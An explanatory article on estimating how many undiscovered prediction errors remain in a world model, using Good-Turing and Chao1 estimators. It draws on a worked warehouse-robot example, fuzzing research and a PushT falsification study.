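# Estimating undiscovered errors in a world model from the rate at which falsification finds new ones

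## What the rate of new discoveries can reveal about errors not yet found

A world model predicts how an environment responds to actions, and it can be learned from data or built by hand. A robot or self-driving car can use one to predict the result of an action before taking it. Its planner proposes many plans, uses the world model to predict the outcome of each, and carries out the plan whose predicted outcome scores best. Because bad predictions lead to bad plans, engineers search for them before relying on the model. This search is called falsification, and the algorithm that runs it is called the falsifier.

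Falsification produces a log of errors, which the engineers can then repair or work around. No finite number of random tests can prove that the search found every error, but how often each error recurs in the log gives some evidence about those it missed. If many errors turned up only once, there are probably others still to be found, whereas if nearly all of them turned up dozens of times, a longer search will mostly find the same ones again. Statisticians developed ways to quantify this in the 1940s and 1950s, for codebreaking and for counting animal species, and software testers later adopted their methods.

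### A warehouse robot and its log

Suppose a robot carries crates between the racks of a warehouse. Its world model takes a situation (the robot's position and speed, the load, the state of the floor, the obstacles nearby) and a plan (a few seconds of steering and braking commands), and predicts where the robot and the crate will end up. Engineers test these predictions against a trusted reference, a slow and detailed physics simulator that they have checked against the real robot and whose results they accept as true. Each test, called a rollout, runs the same situation and plan through both. If the world model predicts that the crate stays put but it slides off in the reference, the rollout counts as a failure. Rollouts cannot detect errors that the reference shares with the world model.

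The falsifier in this example is the simplest kind, a random sampler. It draws each situation and plan independently, with the same probabilities every time (its sampling distribution). The statistics require this because they treat the log as a random sample from one unchanging population. A falsifier that steers towards errors it has already found breaks this condition.

Suppose the sampler runs 10,000 rollouts and 300 of them fail. The engineers sort the failures into 40 error classes, putting each failure in exactly one class, and count each class as one error. For example, one class might hold every rollout in which the world model underestimates the braking distance under a heavy load.

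| Times the class appears | Error classes | Failing rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| once | 12 | 12 |
| twice | 6 | 12 |
| 3 times | 4 | 12 |
| 4 times | 3 | 12 |
| 5 times | 2 | 10 |
| 6 times or more | 13 | 242 |
| all | 40 | 300 |

Error classes here correspond to species in ecology. A class seen exactly once is a singleton, and one seen exactly twice is a doubleton. Statisticians write the number of singletons as f1, the number of doubletons as f2, and so on. In this log, f1 = 12 and f2 = 6. The counts are very uneven, with 13 classes accounting for 242 of the 300 failures and the 12 singletons accounting for 12.

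The discovery curve plots the number of distinct classes found against the number of rollouts. In a log like this one, it climbs quickly at first and then flattens. *The Statistical Compass* (Cui, 2026), a statistics textbook, warns that a slowing curve does not mean every type has been found, and works out the simplest case, in which all types are equally likely. With 1,000 such types, its formula gives about 865 found after 2,000 draws. By then, only about one draw in seven finds a new type, but about 135 types are still missing. Discoveries continue for longer when some types are far rarer than others, as is true of real species and real errors.

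### Why the rare classes matter most

Let p be the chance that a given class turns up in any one rollout. The chance that it appears in none of n independent rollouts is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). For 10,000 rollouts, this gives the following values.

| Chance per rollout | Expected appearances | Never appears | Appears once | Appears twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 20 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
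| 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 37% | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% |

A class like the one in the top row is practically certain to be in the log. It would turn up about twenty times however many other errors the search had missed, so its count can't be used to estimate how many are missing. The rarer classes further down are more useful for this. A class with a chance of 1 in 10,000 is as likely to appear exactly once as not at all, so for each singleton of this kind we should expect about one class that the search missed. At 1 in 100,000, there are about ten missed classes for each singleton.

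We can't tell which row a particular singleton comes from, but twelve of them together are good evidence that the sampler has found only some of the rare errors. A log without singletons would be only partly reassuring, because 10,000 rollouts would miss all five of a set of error classes with a one-in-a-million chance each per rollout about 95% of the time.

*When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter in the online software-testing textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, explains the intuition more plainly. It says that the chance of meeting an item that has appeared only once is a good upper bound on the chance of meeting one that has never appeared, since the latter is evidently rarer. This is a rule of thumb, because an item that appeared once by luck may be rarer than one that never appeared.

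### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

"How much is still out there?" can mean at least three things, and a log supports them to very different degrees.

One is the number of remaining classes, meaning distinct errors the sampler could produce but has not. An error that comes up once in 20,000 rollouts counts the same as one that comes up once in a billion.

The discovery probability is the chance that the next rollout from the same sampler shows a class not yet in the log. It is the sum of the chances of all the hidden classes, and statisticians also call it the missing mass. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) has separate symbols for the missing mass and the number of missing species. The distinction matters because very different numbers of hidden classes can have the same missing mass. For example, twelve hidden classes with a chance of 1 in 10,000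 each have a discovery probability of 0.0012, and so do 1,200 hidden classes with a chance of one in a million each. After 10,000 rollouts, both cases would leave about a dozen singletons, but another 10,000 would find seven or eight of the twelve classes and only about twelve of the 1,200. The number of singletons divided by the number of tests is therefore a fair estimate of the discovery probability, but it cannot by itself settle how many errors remain. The doubletons help there, because the 1,200 very rare classes would hardly ever produce one.

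Every new class in the warehouse log is an error, so the discovery probability is also the residual risk, the chance that the next test triggers an error nobody has found. When testers count something other than errors, such as the paths an input can take through a program, the discovery probability is only an upper bound on the risk, because most new paths are harmless.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to AI agents that may leak a key or delete a database. They prove that, with independent draws from a fixed distribution, the chance of discovering an unseen failure never rises as testing goes on. They also prove that if the possible outputs are countable (could in principle be listed), enough testing brings that chance as close to zero as the tester likes.

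The same guarantee does not cover the chance that a different searcher hits one of the hidden classes, because the errors are the same but their probabilities change. If the sampler generates class i with probability p_i and the planner generates it with probability q_i, the discovery probability is the sum of p_i over the hidden classes, and the planner's risk is the sum of q_i over those classes. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that the robot can clip a corner without touching the rack. The random sampler may steer into that corner once in a million rollouts, while a planner that optimizes for short routes may do so every morning. Li and colleagues draw a related distinction between software testing, which usually aims to cover the inputs evenly, and AI testing, which needs to cover how the system will be used after deployment. They extend their method to test tasks drawn from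 a different distribution than the one expected in use, provided the difference is known.

### From Enigma to software testing

The mathematics began in codebreaking. Part of the key for the German navy's Enigma machine was a group of three letters that an operator picked from a printed book. Operators picked some groups more often than others. The Fuzzing Book mentions a preference for the top left corner of a page and for the first and last few pages. Alan Turing, working at Bletchley Park, wanted to know the probability that the next message used a group the codebreakers had already seen, and so the probability that it used a new one.

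The textbook simulates a much simpler version of the problem. After 2,000 messages, 1,009 of the 17,576 possible groups have appeared, 802 of them exactly once. Dividing 802 by 2,000 gives an estimated chance of 0.401 that the next message brings a new group. In 1,000 further simulated messages, the share that brought a new group was 0.412.

I. J. Good was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) dates Turing's statistical ideas to 1940 or 1941 and recalls that Turing derived this one from an urn model, the textbook picture of drawing balls at random. According to *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023), Good revealed only in 1976 that he had worked on the naval Enigma as Turing's assistant. When he published the method, he wrote about animals. *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population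 Parameters* (Good, 1953) imagines a random sample from a population of many species. It shows that the chance of the next animal belonging to a new species is roughly the number of species seen exactly once divided by the sample size, and credits Turing with the formula from which this follows. From the start, the method estimated the chance of discovering a new species, and Good mostly declined to estimate how many species remained unseen.

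Ronald Fisher, Steven Corbet and C. B. Williams showed in 1943, as Cui recounts, that the number of species a collector catches only once or twice provides information about the species the collector never catches. The same approach applies to anything that comes in repeating types. In 1976, Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted applied it to Shakespeare, whose known works contain 31,534 different words, 14,376 of which he used once and 4,343 twice. Their models were consistent with him knowing at least 35,000 more words that do not appear in those works.

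Ecologists' estimators reached software testing much later. Fuzzing is automated testing that runs a program on enormous numbers of generated inputs, and until recently its users could do little more than guess when to stop. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), short for software testing as species discovery, proposed treating fuzzing as an ecological survey. Each test input corresponds to an individual animal, and the program's input space to the forest. An input's species is whatever the tester wants to discover, such as the path the input takes through the program or the way it makes the program crash. This mapping let Böhme use the ecologists' estimators unchanged.

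One of his examples shows how the time since the last discovery can mislead. He ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on libjpeg-turbo, a library that decodes images. After 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths, the latest of them 18 minutes earlier. After 24 hours it had found only about 150 more, but the latest was 31 seconds old, which would suggest that new paths were now coming faster. Over the same period, the number of singletons, paths that only one input had exercised, fell from 447 to 95, while the number of inputs roughly doubled, from 63.6 million to 124.8 million. The estimated probability that the next input would find a new path therefore fell from about 7 in a million to about 0.8 in a million.

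Böhme hypothesizes that the rare species a fuzzer has already found contain nearly all the information a campaign can provide about undiscovered species, including how many there are and how common they are, as long as those species lie "within the fuzzer's search space". He tested this on six open-source programs with a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing, and found that the estimates became less biased and more precise as inputs accumulated. He calls the study preliminary. Because it used only one fuzzer, it supports the hypothesis only for species within that fuzzer's search space.

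The restriction is easy to overlook, and a more informal statement of the hypothesis in the same article omits it. Elsewhere, Böhme states explicitly that the estimates hold only for the tested program and the inputs that the fuzzer can generate. He compares this to using a net, where counting the catch cannot reveal how many animals were small enough to slip through the mesh. In the warehouse, if the sampler never generates a crate heavier than 40 kilograms, every error that needs a heavier crate has a sampling probability of zero. There could be none of these errors or a thousand, and the log would still contain 40 classes and 12 singletons.

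## Deciding what counts as one error in a world model

The warehouse engineers sorted 300 failing rollouts into 40 classes before they counted singletons. An ecologist can usually look up which species an animal belongs to, but world models have no established list of error classes, so the engineers had to define their own. Different classes would give a different f1 and f2, and so a different estimate, from the same failures. Software testers had a milder form of this problem, and their counts were still off by factors of tens to thousands.

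### How fuzzing gets classes it can count

A crash is easy to identify as an error because it is wrong whatever the program was meant to do, so the tester does not need to know the correct output. It is also clear whether a crash happened, and in most programs the same input reproduces it. Add-on tools can turn quieter faults into crashes. AddressSanitizer, for example, makes a program crash when it reads or writes memory it should not touch.

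Crashes are also rare, so there may be none to count. Böhme fuzzed libjpeg-turbo for a week with 973 million inputs and got no crashes. He used paths as a stand-in for bugs, counting a crashing and a non-crashing input as different species even if they took the same path. Program branches and statements can serve the same purpose. These classes are conventions too. AFL, for example, treats two paths as one if they cross the same links between blocks of code a similar number of times. But the fuzzer applies the convention automatically and in the same way to every input.

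Sorting crashes into bugs is harder, because thousands of crashing inputs may share one cause. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey, describes several methods. Many tools group crashes by stack hash, a short code computed from the chain of function calls active at the moment of the crash. AFL instead counts a crash as unique if it reached a link in the code that no earlier crash reached, or missed one that all earlier crashes shared. A more elaborate method works backwards from the crash through the data that led to it.

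*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) checked how well these rules find real bugs, counting two crashes as the same bug if one minimal fix stops both. The researchers took 57,142 inputs that crash cxxfilt, a small utility that decodes the names of C++ functions, and ran each on 812 versions of the program to find which change stopped the crash. Nine fixes accounted for nearly all the crashes. AFL's rule had counted 57,044 of the inputs as unique, and stack hashes gave 595 groups. About 16% of the hashes covered crashes from more than one bug. One bug had only two crashing inputs, and both shared their hashes with other bugs, so a tester who relied on stack hashes would have discarded it, even though f1 and f2 depend on bugs that rare.

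Newer tools still produce different counts. Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues (2025), in *GPTrace*, used a language model to turn crash reports into vectors, then clustered the vectors. For one program with eight known bugs, this method found 22 groups, while three older methods found 825, four and one. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes a bug in firmware, the software built into devices, that can leave two different call chains depending on when a hardware interrupt arrives. *PatchIsland* (2026) returns to the idea of one fix per bug and automates it, filing a new crash as a duplicate if an existing patch already stops it.

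### What a world model lacks

A world model that predicts badly still returns a position for the robot and the crate instead of crashing. That position is always off by some amount, perhaps 2 centimetres or 2 metres. Someone has to decide how large an error counts as a failure, and measuring each error requires running the slow reference simulator. The simulator may also include randomness. If it varies the floor's grip slightly between runs, the same plan can pass once and fail the next time.

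Errors also have no clear boundaries. If the world model underestimates the braking distance at 2.0 metres per second with a 30-kilogram crate, it will almost certainly do the same at 2.1 metres per second with 31 kilograms. Few engineers would count these two failing inputs as two errors. Mispredicting a skid on an icy ramp would be a different error, but nothing in the model determines where one ends and the other begins.

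### A search for failing inputs in PushT

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) had to settle several of these questions to search world models for bad predictions in *Where World Models Break*. Their main test case is PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block towards a goal. The world model, LeWorldModel, sees three frames and predicts three more.

Shi and colleagues search only over "valid natural inputs". An input can be a starting position, a goal or an opening series of actions, and it is valid if the environment accepts it through its ordinary controls and it passes checks fixed in advance. Doctored images and impossible states do not qualify. In PushT, an input consists of the horizontal and vertical positions of the agent, the block and the goal. Each of these six numbers can take five values, which gives 15,625 combinations. Removing those that put the agent or the goal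 within 80 pixels of the block leaves 12,016 candidates.

The simulator provides the reference. Each candidate is run in the simulator and the world model with eight random seeds (numbers that fix the chance elements of a run), and the squared error of the prediction is measured at its last step. The average of the four largest errors is called the prediction risk. During the search, a penalty is subtracted for candidates in which the block hardly moves, so that the search does not fill up with uneventful cases.

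Shi and colleagues compared three searchers on this grid. Random search picks candidates without using earlier scores. GP-UCB fits a statistical model to the scores so far and tries the candidate whose score could plausibly be highest. BasinLens, their own method, adds candidates that differ in one coordinate from the worst cases found so far. Each searcher had 64 runs of up to 64 queries, and a run succeeded if it found a candidate that scored at least 1.60. Random search succeeded in 10.9% of runs, GP-UCB in 40.6% and BasinLens in 54.7%. BasinLens's lead over random search is far too large to be luck. Its lead over GP-UCB is less certain (p = 0.061), and Shi and colleagues treat it as descriptive only.

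A search for extreme scores also picks up scores that were high by luck. Shi and colleagues therefore froze their search results and retested some of the selected inputs on seeds the search had not seen. Over 128 runs on a library of 576 candidates, BasinLens had selected 27 different inputs, 24 of which had complete results on 16 fresh seeds. The failures recurred, but the average risk of these 24 inputs was 1.311, only about 10% above the 1.186 for the simulator's default starting position on the same seeds.

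Shi and colleagues also tested the neighbors of selected inputs in a library of 3,510 candidates, moving one coordinate at a time to the next value on the grid. The average risk was 1.252 around the eight highest-scoring inputs, compared with 0.608 around inputs with middling scores and 0.546 around random ones. An independent set of runs gave a smaller gap in the same direction (0.997 against about 0.65). This is good evidence that severe errors in PushT cluster among neighboring inputs. They did not repeat either check on the inputs found in the 12,016-candidate grid, which include the severe failures behind the success rates above.

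The paper does not estimate how often the world model fails or how many failures are left. Shi and colleagues say that their libraries do not indicate failure rates in use, and that a ranked list of failures does not mean the search found every high-risk region. The 10.9% is the chance that 64 random queries include at least one severe case, and we can use it to roughly estimate the number of severe candidates in the grid. Seven successes in 64 runs would fit with about 20 severe candidates among the 12,016, although so few successes are also compatible with anything from about 10 to 45. Those candidates might form twenty patches or one, and we cannot tell which from the success rates.

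### Choosing the error measure and the threshold

The log can only include mistakes that the chosen measure detects. LeWorldModel does not output positions, so Shi and colleagues trained a separate decoder, called a probe, to read them from the model's internal state. A large error could therefore come from the probe. They tested this in TwoRooms, a navigation task, where changing only the starting point raised the error in predicted position from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels, while the probe's own error rose from 1.13 to 1.66. The probe does not explain that failure, though they still describe their results as failures of the model and the probe together. For other world models they measured errors in visual features or image frames, and they warn that the scores cannot be compared across models. For the same reason, counts of error classes from different models can't be compared directly.

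A measure should also give high scores to the errors that lead to bad plans. Shi and colleagues compared two controllers that chose among the same 16 kinds of proposed plan, one ranking them with the world model and the other with the simulator. On four inputs with high prediction risk, the controller that used the simulator scored 0.525 higher, on a scale where 1 means the block reaches the goal. In a second comparison, with 24 proposals, it scored 0.443 higher on the highest-risk inputs, 0.471 higher on inputs with middling risk and 0.328 higher on random ones. With only four inputs in each group, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the world model's poor guidance in planning was not caused by large prediction errors.

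A single number may also not show what kind of mistake the model made. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares generated rollouts with reference runs by the type of failure and the stage where it happens. World models that were better at predicting whether a robot's policy would succeed could still be wrong about which failures occurred or when.

The threshold determines which values of the measure count as errors. Shi and colleagues fixed their thresholds before the search and reported results for several, so we can see how much the choice matters. These are the success rates with 64 queries.

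| Threshold | Random search | GP-UCB | BasinLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | 35.9% | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| 1.60 | 10.9% | 40.6% | 54.7% |
| 1.62 | 7.8% | 28.1% | 32.8% |

Lowering the threshold by about 3%, from 1.60 to 1.55, more than triples the success rate of random search. The ranking of the searchers does not change, but an estimate of remaining errors depends on the counts, which change a lot. Raising the threshold shortens the log and can also create singletons, because a class that appears five times when the limit is 10 centimetres may appear only once when it is 30.

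The threshold is best based on how the model will be used. If the robot's planner always leaves 15 centimetres between a crate and a rack, an error larger than that can turn a safe plan into a collision, and a smaller one usually can't. The engineers should set the threshold before the search starts, since otherwise they could adjust it until the estimate looked good.

### Repeating runs on fresh seeds

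If chance variation in the simulator makes one correct prediction in 1,000 look like a failure, 10,000 rollouts will produce about ten false failures. Because these occur in unrelated places, most will look like new error classes seen once. The warehouse log has only twelve singletons, so noise at this level could account for nearly all of them.

Rerunning each failure with a fresh seed, and counting it only if it fails again, would cut false failures to about one in a million rollouts if the two runs are independent. But some real errors are intermittent. If the crate slides in only 30% of runs, this rule will discard 70% of the sightings. Scoring each input over several seeds, as Shi and colleagues do, handles this better, because an input that goes badly wrong in a few runs out of eight still gets a high score. Each test then takes eight rollouts, and the number of tests in the estimate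 is the number of inputs, not the number of rollouts.

Fuzzing also requires deciding what counts as one error, on a smaller scale. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models find bugs, counts a crash only if the input crashes the program all three times it is run, with the same signature each time. The signature consists of the fault type and up to three function names.

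### Grouping failures into classes

One rule, borrowed from software, counts failures as the same error if a single repair removes them all. This can work for a hand-built world model, where an engineer can correct the friction formula, for example, and see which failures disappear. But a learned model is usually repaired by training it on more data, which changes its predictions everywhere and may remove several unrelated errors at once, so there is no minimal repair to use for counting errors.

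Engineers can also group failures by where they occur. Shi and colleagues do something like this in a side analysis, where they link any two high-scoring inputs that differ in a single coordinate and treat each connected set as a unit. On a different world model, BasinLens found on average 4.9 inputs from the unit it covered best, against 3.2 for GP-UCB. They count this as a success, which it is for a search, but in a species count it would mean more sightings of one class rather than more classes. They could identify these units only because they had scored every input in a library of 512. Engineers who have tested a small part of the possible inputs do not know whether two failures are connected, and a lower threshold or a finer grid would join units that look separate.

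Researchers can instead group failures by how the prediction goes wrong. Two patterns recur in the cases that Shi and colleagues examined closely. Either the predicted scene freezes at an early moment while the real one moves on, or the predicted agent stays on the wrong side of an opening that the real agent passes through. The types and stages in *WorldFailBench* could also serve as groups. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) groups language model failures by the kind of mistake. It combines each question with a description of the mistake before clustering, because clustering the questions alone tends to sort failures by topic.

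Clustering software can make f1, the number of errors found exactly once, much too low. Huang and colleagues use HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups and labels isolated points as noise. Their noise rates run from 31.7% to 50.5% across target models, and two rival methods reached 60.9% and 77.2%. Leaving out isolated failures makes sense for describing recurring weaknesses, but those failures are the singletons that f1 counts. Herter and colleagues use the same algorithm but count each noise point as a separate class, which avoids the loss. When several groupings fit about equally well, however, they choose the one with the fewest classes, because a bug missed this way will probably turn up again in the next round of fixing. This is sensible for saving developers' time, but it lowers the estimate of how many errors remain.

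The 300 warehouse failures show how much the rule matters. The engineers sorted them into 40 classes by the kind of wrong prediction and by the load. They could also have separated failures in different aisles, or ignored the load. In the table, the estimated chance of a new class is f1 divided by the 10,000 rollouts, and the estimated number of hidden classes is the Chao1 term, f1² / (2 × f2).

| Failures grouped by | Classes found | f1 | f2 | Chance the next rollout shows a new class | Classes still hidden |
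|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind of error, load and aisle | 80 | 36 | 12 | 0.36% | 54 |
| kind of error and load | 40 | 12 | 6 | 0.12% | 12 |
| kind of error only | 15 | 2 | 2 | 0.02% | 1 |

The world model, the rollouts and the overall failure rate of 3% are the same in every row. Merging classes can never increase f1, because a failure that is alone in a merged class was already alone before the merge. The estimated chance of a new class therefore stays the same or falls. It ranges from the failure rate, when every failure is its own class and f1 is 300, to zero, when all failures share one class. Someone who wants a reassuring number can get one by grouping failures coarsely.

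The rows measure different things, so none of them is wrong. The top row gives the chance of meeting either a new kind of error or a known kind in a new aisle, and the bottom row covers only new kinds. The right row depends on what the engineers will do about a class of errors once they find it. If they plan to slow the robot down whenever it carries a heavy load, the aisle makes no difference and they need the middle row. They should write down their rule for sorting failures into classes before they look at the counts, and make it exact enough that two people would sort the same failure the same way. The rule must also cover rollouts that go wrong in two ways, for example by assigning each rollout to its earliest error. Engineers who would rather record both errors can use Böhme's version of his framework for inputs that belong to several species at once.

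### When a new class is real

A supposed new class can be false because the failure was a fluke, because the failure is real but belongs to a class already in the log, or because someone turned a single odd case into a general claim such as "the model fails on wet floors". Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, studied claims of this last kind, made by systems in which one AI model searches another for patterns of behaviour. The existing methods they tested had a false discovery rate, the expected share of reported patterns that are false, of between 0.4 and 0.95.

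Their remedy is to use half the queries to look for patterns and the other half to test them, keeping only those with strong enough evidence. This brought the false discovery rate down to about their target of 10%, but it also reduced the number of true patterns found with the same number of queries by 36% on average. Their improved method, DISCO, recovers some of the loss by not requiring the number of candidate patterns to be fixed in advance.

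Those experiments used language and image models, so the rates do not carry over to world models, but the trade-off does. False classes are nearly always singletons, since a fluke rarely happens twice in the same place. If four of the warehouse's twelve singletons are flukes, the estimated chance of a new class should be 0.08% instead of 0.12%. The engineers should apply the same test to every failure when it occurs, including failures in familiar classes. If they retest only the singletons and remove those that fail to recur, a strict test will also remove real, rare errors, and f1 will fall for a reason unrelated to how much the search has left to find. If they are still in doubt about a singleton, keeping it makes the estimate too high, which is usually safer than making it too low.

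### What the log has to keep

Lists of known bugs normally have one entry per bug. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* keeps such a list for each run, adding a crash signature only if it is not already there. This is fine for counting distinct crashes, but it loses f1 and f2. If the warehouse engineers reduced their log to one entry per class, it would show 40 classes with one sighting each. Anyone who took this for the full record would estimate the chance of a new class at 0.4%, more than three times too high, and could not compute Chao1 because there would be no doubletons.

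The log therefore has to keep every sighting of every class, and the total number of tests, including those that passed. Böhme points out that AFL needs to maintain only the two numbers f1 and f2 as it runs. This suits a fuzzer that goes through a hundred million inputs a day, but those two numbers aren't enough to regroup the failures afterwards. Engineers run far fewer tests on a world model, so they can store each one in full, with its input, seeds, prediction, reference outcome and raw error. They can then change the threshold or the grouping rule and count again. They also need to record which version of the world model they tested and how the falsifier chose its inputs, since a change in either starts a new population.

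Shi and colleagues record the input, the seeds, the error for every seed, the score and the order of the queries. Their searchers never test the same input twice within a run, so an error can be seen again only through another input in the same class. Without a grouping rule, every failure in a run would be a singleton.

### Dozens of queries against millions of runs

In Böhme's example, AFL ran about 1,400 inputs a second, and Google's OSS-Fuzz service was running about 10 trillion a day when he wrote. By comparison, with a budget of 64 candidates, Shi and colleagues score each one on eight seeds, for a total of 512 simulator rollouts. Scoring their whole grid would take about 96,000 rollouts. A reference that involves a physical robot would be slower still.

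With 64 tests, one singleton puts the chance of a new class at 1 in 64, or 1.6%, and the only smaller estimate the method can give is zero, whereas Böhme's campaign could measure a chance below one in a million. There are also too few failures to count. The 64 random-search runs on the PushT grid made 4,096 queries in total, and at the rate implied by their success they would have found only seven or eight severe failures. The estimate would equal the failure rate if each of these fell into a different class, and zero if they all fell into one. The runs that used GP-UCB or BasinLens found more, but their queries depended on earlier results, so their counts do not come from one fixed population.

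Engineers with a small budget can define coarse error classes, which recur often enough to count but can hide distinct errors, or they can lower the severity threshold and count milder errors, which occur more often. Either way, they have to argue separately that the resulting estimate is informative about the severe, specific errors they care about. The warehouse's 10,000 rollouts lie between the two extremes and are enough to make f1 and f2 useful under the middle rule.

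## Estimating the chance that the next test finds a new error

The Good-Turing estimator divides the number of singletons by the number of rollouts. In the warehouse log, this is 12 out of 10,000, which gives an estimated 0.12% chance that the next rollout shows a new class. It is not obvious why the number of classes seen once should estimate the chance of seeing a new one. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025) recount in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* that Turing had a straightforward demonstration, but Good later forgot the details and justified the formula another way in his 1953 paper. The argument below is also simple, but nobody knows whether it resembles Turing's.

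### Leaving out one test at a time

Suppose the engineers take one rollout out of the log and treat it as the next test. It would be a discovery if it showed an error class that none of the other 9,999 rollouts contain. If it passed, or if it failed in the same way as another rollout, it would not be a discovery. It would be one only if it were a singleton, the sole member of its error class.

One such check gives very little information, because the answer is just yes or no. But the engineers can leave out each of the 10,000 rollouts in turn and calculate the fraction of yes answers. Twelve are yes, so the fraction is 12/10,000. Each left-out rollout can represent a new one, because the sampler drew it in the same way as the others and independently of them. On average, then, f1/n equals the discovery probability after n − 1 tests.

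The engineers want the discovery probability after n tests, which is slightly lower, because one more test can only shrink the set of hidden classes. For a class with chance p per rollout, the sizes are easy to work out:

- its average contribution to f1/n is p(1 − p)^(n−1);
- its average contribution to the true discovery probability after n tests is p(1 − p)^n;
- the difference is p²(1 − p)^(n−1).

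The chance that the class appears exactly once is np(1 − p)^(n−1), so the difference is 1/n times p times that chance. Summing over all classes gives 1/n times the expected combined probability of the singleton classes. A combined probability cannot exceed 1, so on average the Good-Turing estimate is too high by at most 1/n.

For the warehouse, 1/n is 0.01 percentage points, and the average excess is about 0.12% of that, which the engineers can ignore. The 0.12% is the estimated combined probability of the singleton classes, which also comes from leaving out one test at a time. A left-out rollout belongs to a class that appears exactly once among the others if it is one of the two members of a doubleton, so the estimate is 2 × f2/n.

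*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the estimator to data that has distances between observations instead of classes. An observation counts as new if it lies further than a chosen distance from all the others. Engineers who can't agree on a rule for grouping failing inputs could use this version, but the estimate would depend on the distance they chose, just as it would on the grouping rule.

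### What the derivation requires

The argument requires that any rollout can be treated as if it were the next one, which is true if the tests are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The distribution does not have to be uniform or known.

A falsifier that learns from its results breaks this condition, but a plain random sampler can break it too if the engineers are careless about what counts as a test. Suppose they cut each long simulation into ten overlapping rollouts to save computing time, and count each rollout as a test. If a crate slides in one simulation, several neighbouring rollouts contain the same slide, so an error class found in only one simulation is counted several times. The class is then no longer a singleton, and the estimate comes out too low. The simplest remedy is to count the whole simulation as one test. Chang and colleagues note that statisticians have also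 worked on versions of the estimator for data in which each observation depends on the one before.

### Two rates from the same log

The engineers can also estimate the chance that the next failure belongs to a new class by dividing the 12 singletons by the 300 failing rollouts, which gives 4%. The two rates are consistent, since 3% of rollouts fail and 4% of 3% is 0.12%.

The two numbers are useful for different decisions. The 0.12% is about one rollout in 830, so the engineers should expect to run about 830 more rollouts before they find a new kind of error. If each takes a minute in the reference simulator, that is about 14 hours of computing. The 4% is one failure in 25, so the people who examine the failures should expect to go through about 25 of them to find a new kind. Quoting either number without its denominator can confuse readers, because 4% sounds much worse than 0.12%.

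### How far off the estimate could be

The oldest guarantees make no assumption about how common the classes are. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, needed one for a problem much like the warehouse's. They wanted to find the dangerous faults in a power grid when there were too many possible faults to simulate in the minutes available, and their version of the estimator counts only the "interesting" items, just as the engineers count failures and not passes. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true discovery probability is at most

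f1/n + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ)/n).

The lower limit is the same distance below f1/n, less another 1/n for the bias. The √2 accounts for random variation in f1. Changing one rollout can change f1 by at most 2, so f1/n is unlikely to be far from its average. The 1 accounts for random variation in the discovery probability itself, which depends on which classes the sampler happened to hit. David McAllester and Luis Ortiz proved in 2003 that the discovery probability also stays close to its average. As *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) states their result, the chance that this probability exceeds its average by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n).

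For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(4/δ) is 4.38. With 10,000 rollouts the margin is 2.41 × √(4.38/10,000), or about 5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 0 to 5.2%. This doesn't help the engineers, because they can get a lower ceiling from the overall failure rate, without using the classes. Based on the 300 failures, that rate is about 3%, give or take a third of a point, and undiscovered errors cannot be more likely than all errors together. Reducing the margin to 0.12 points would take about 18 million rollouts.

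The margin is so wide because it has to hold for the worst possible distribution of classes, and a better estimator would not narrow it much. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that Good-Turing's worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.617/n, and that no estimator can have a worst case below 0.25/n. For 10,000 rollouts, these correspond to typical errors of about 0.8 and 0.5 percentage points, both several times larger than the 0.12% in question. A narrower interval has to use information from the log about the distribution.

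Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, do this with a guarantee that still holds for any distribution. Their upper margin is (√(6K ln(1/δ)) + 5 ln(1/δ))/n, where K is the number of distinct classes in the sample, and the confidence is 1 − 4δ. The warehouse has 41 classes if the passing rollouts count as one, so the upper limit is 0.67%. Their proof assumes that the number of tests is random, with a Poisson distribution, as it might be if the engineers ran the sampler for a fixed time. They say that similar reasoning works for a fixed number of tests.

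Chang and colleagues compare approximate intervals, which are valid only in the limit of large samples. One treats the error of the estimate as normally distributed, with a standard deviation of √(f1 + 2 × f2)/n. The f1 term accounts for chance variation in the number of singletons, and the f2 term accounts for chance variation in which classes stayed hidden. For the warehouse, √24 is 4.9, so the interval is (12 ± 9.6)/10,000. Another treats the singleton count as a Poisson variable, the usual model for counts of rare events.

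| Interval for the warehouse log (95%) | Valid for | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAllester and Schapire's formula from 2000 | any distribution | 0 | 79% |
| Bubeck and colleagues, using McAllester and Ortiz | any distribution | 0 | 5.2% |
| Ben-Hamou and colleagues | any distribution | 0 | 0.67% |
| Normal approximation | large samples, many singletons | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| Poisson approximation | large samples, few singletons | 0.06% | 0.21% |

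Chang and colleagues simulated 5,000 samples for each of many settings, with classes that were equally common, classes whose chances fell off geometrically, and classes that followed a power law. Neither the Poisson nor the normal approximation was best in every setting, but using the Poisson interval when √(f1 + 2 × f2) is below 2 and the normal one otherwise did well overall. The guaranteed intervals contained the true value nearly 100% of the time because they were much wider than necessary.

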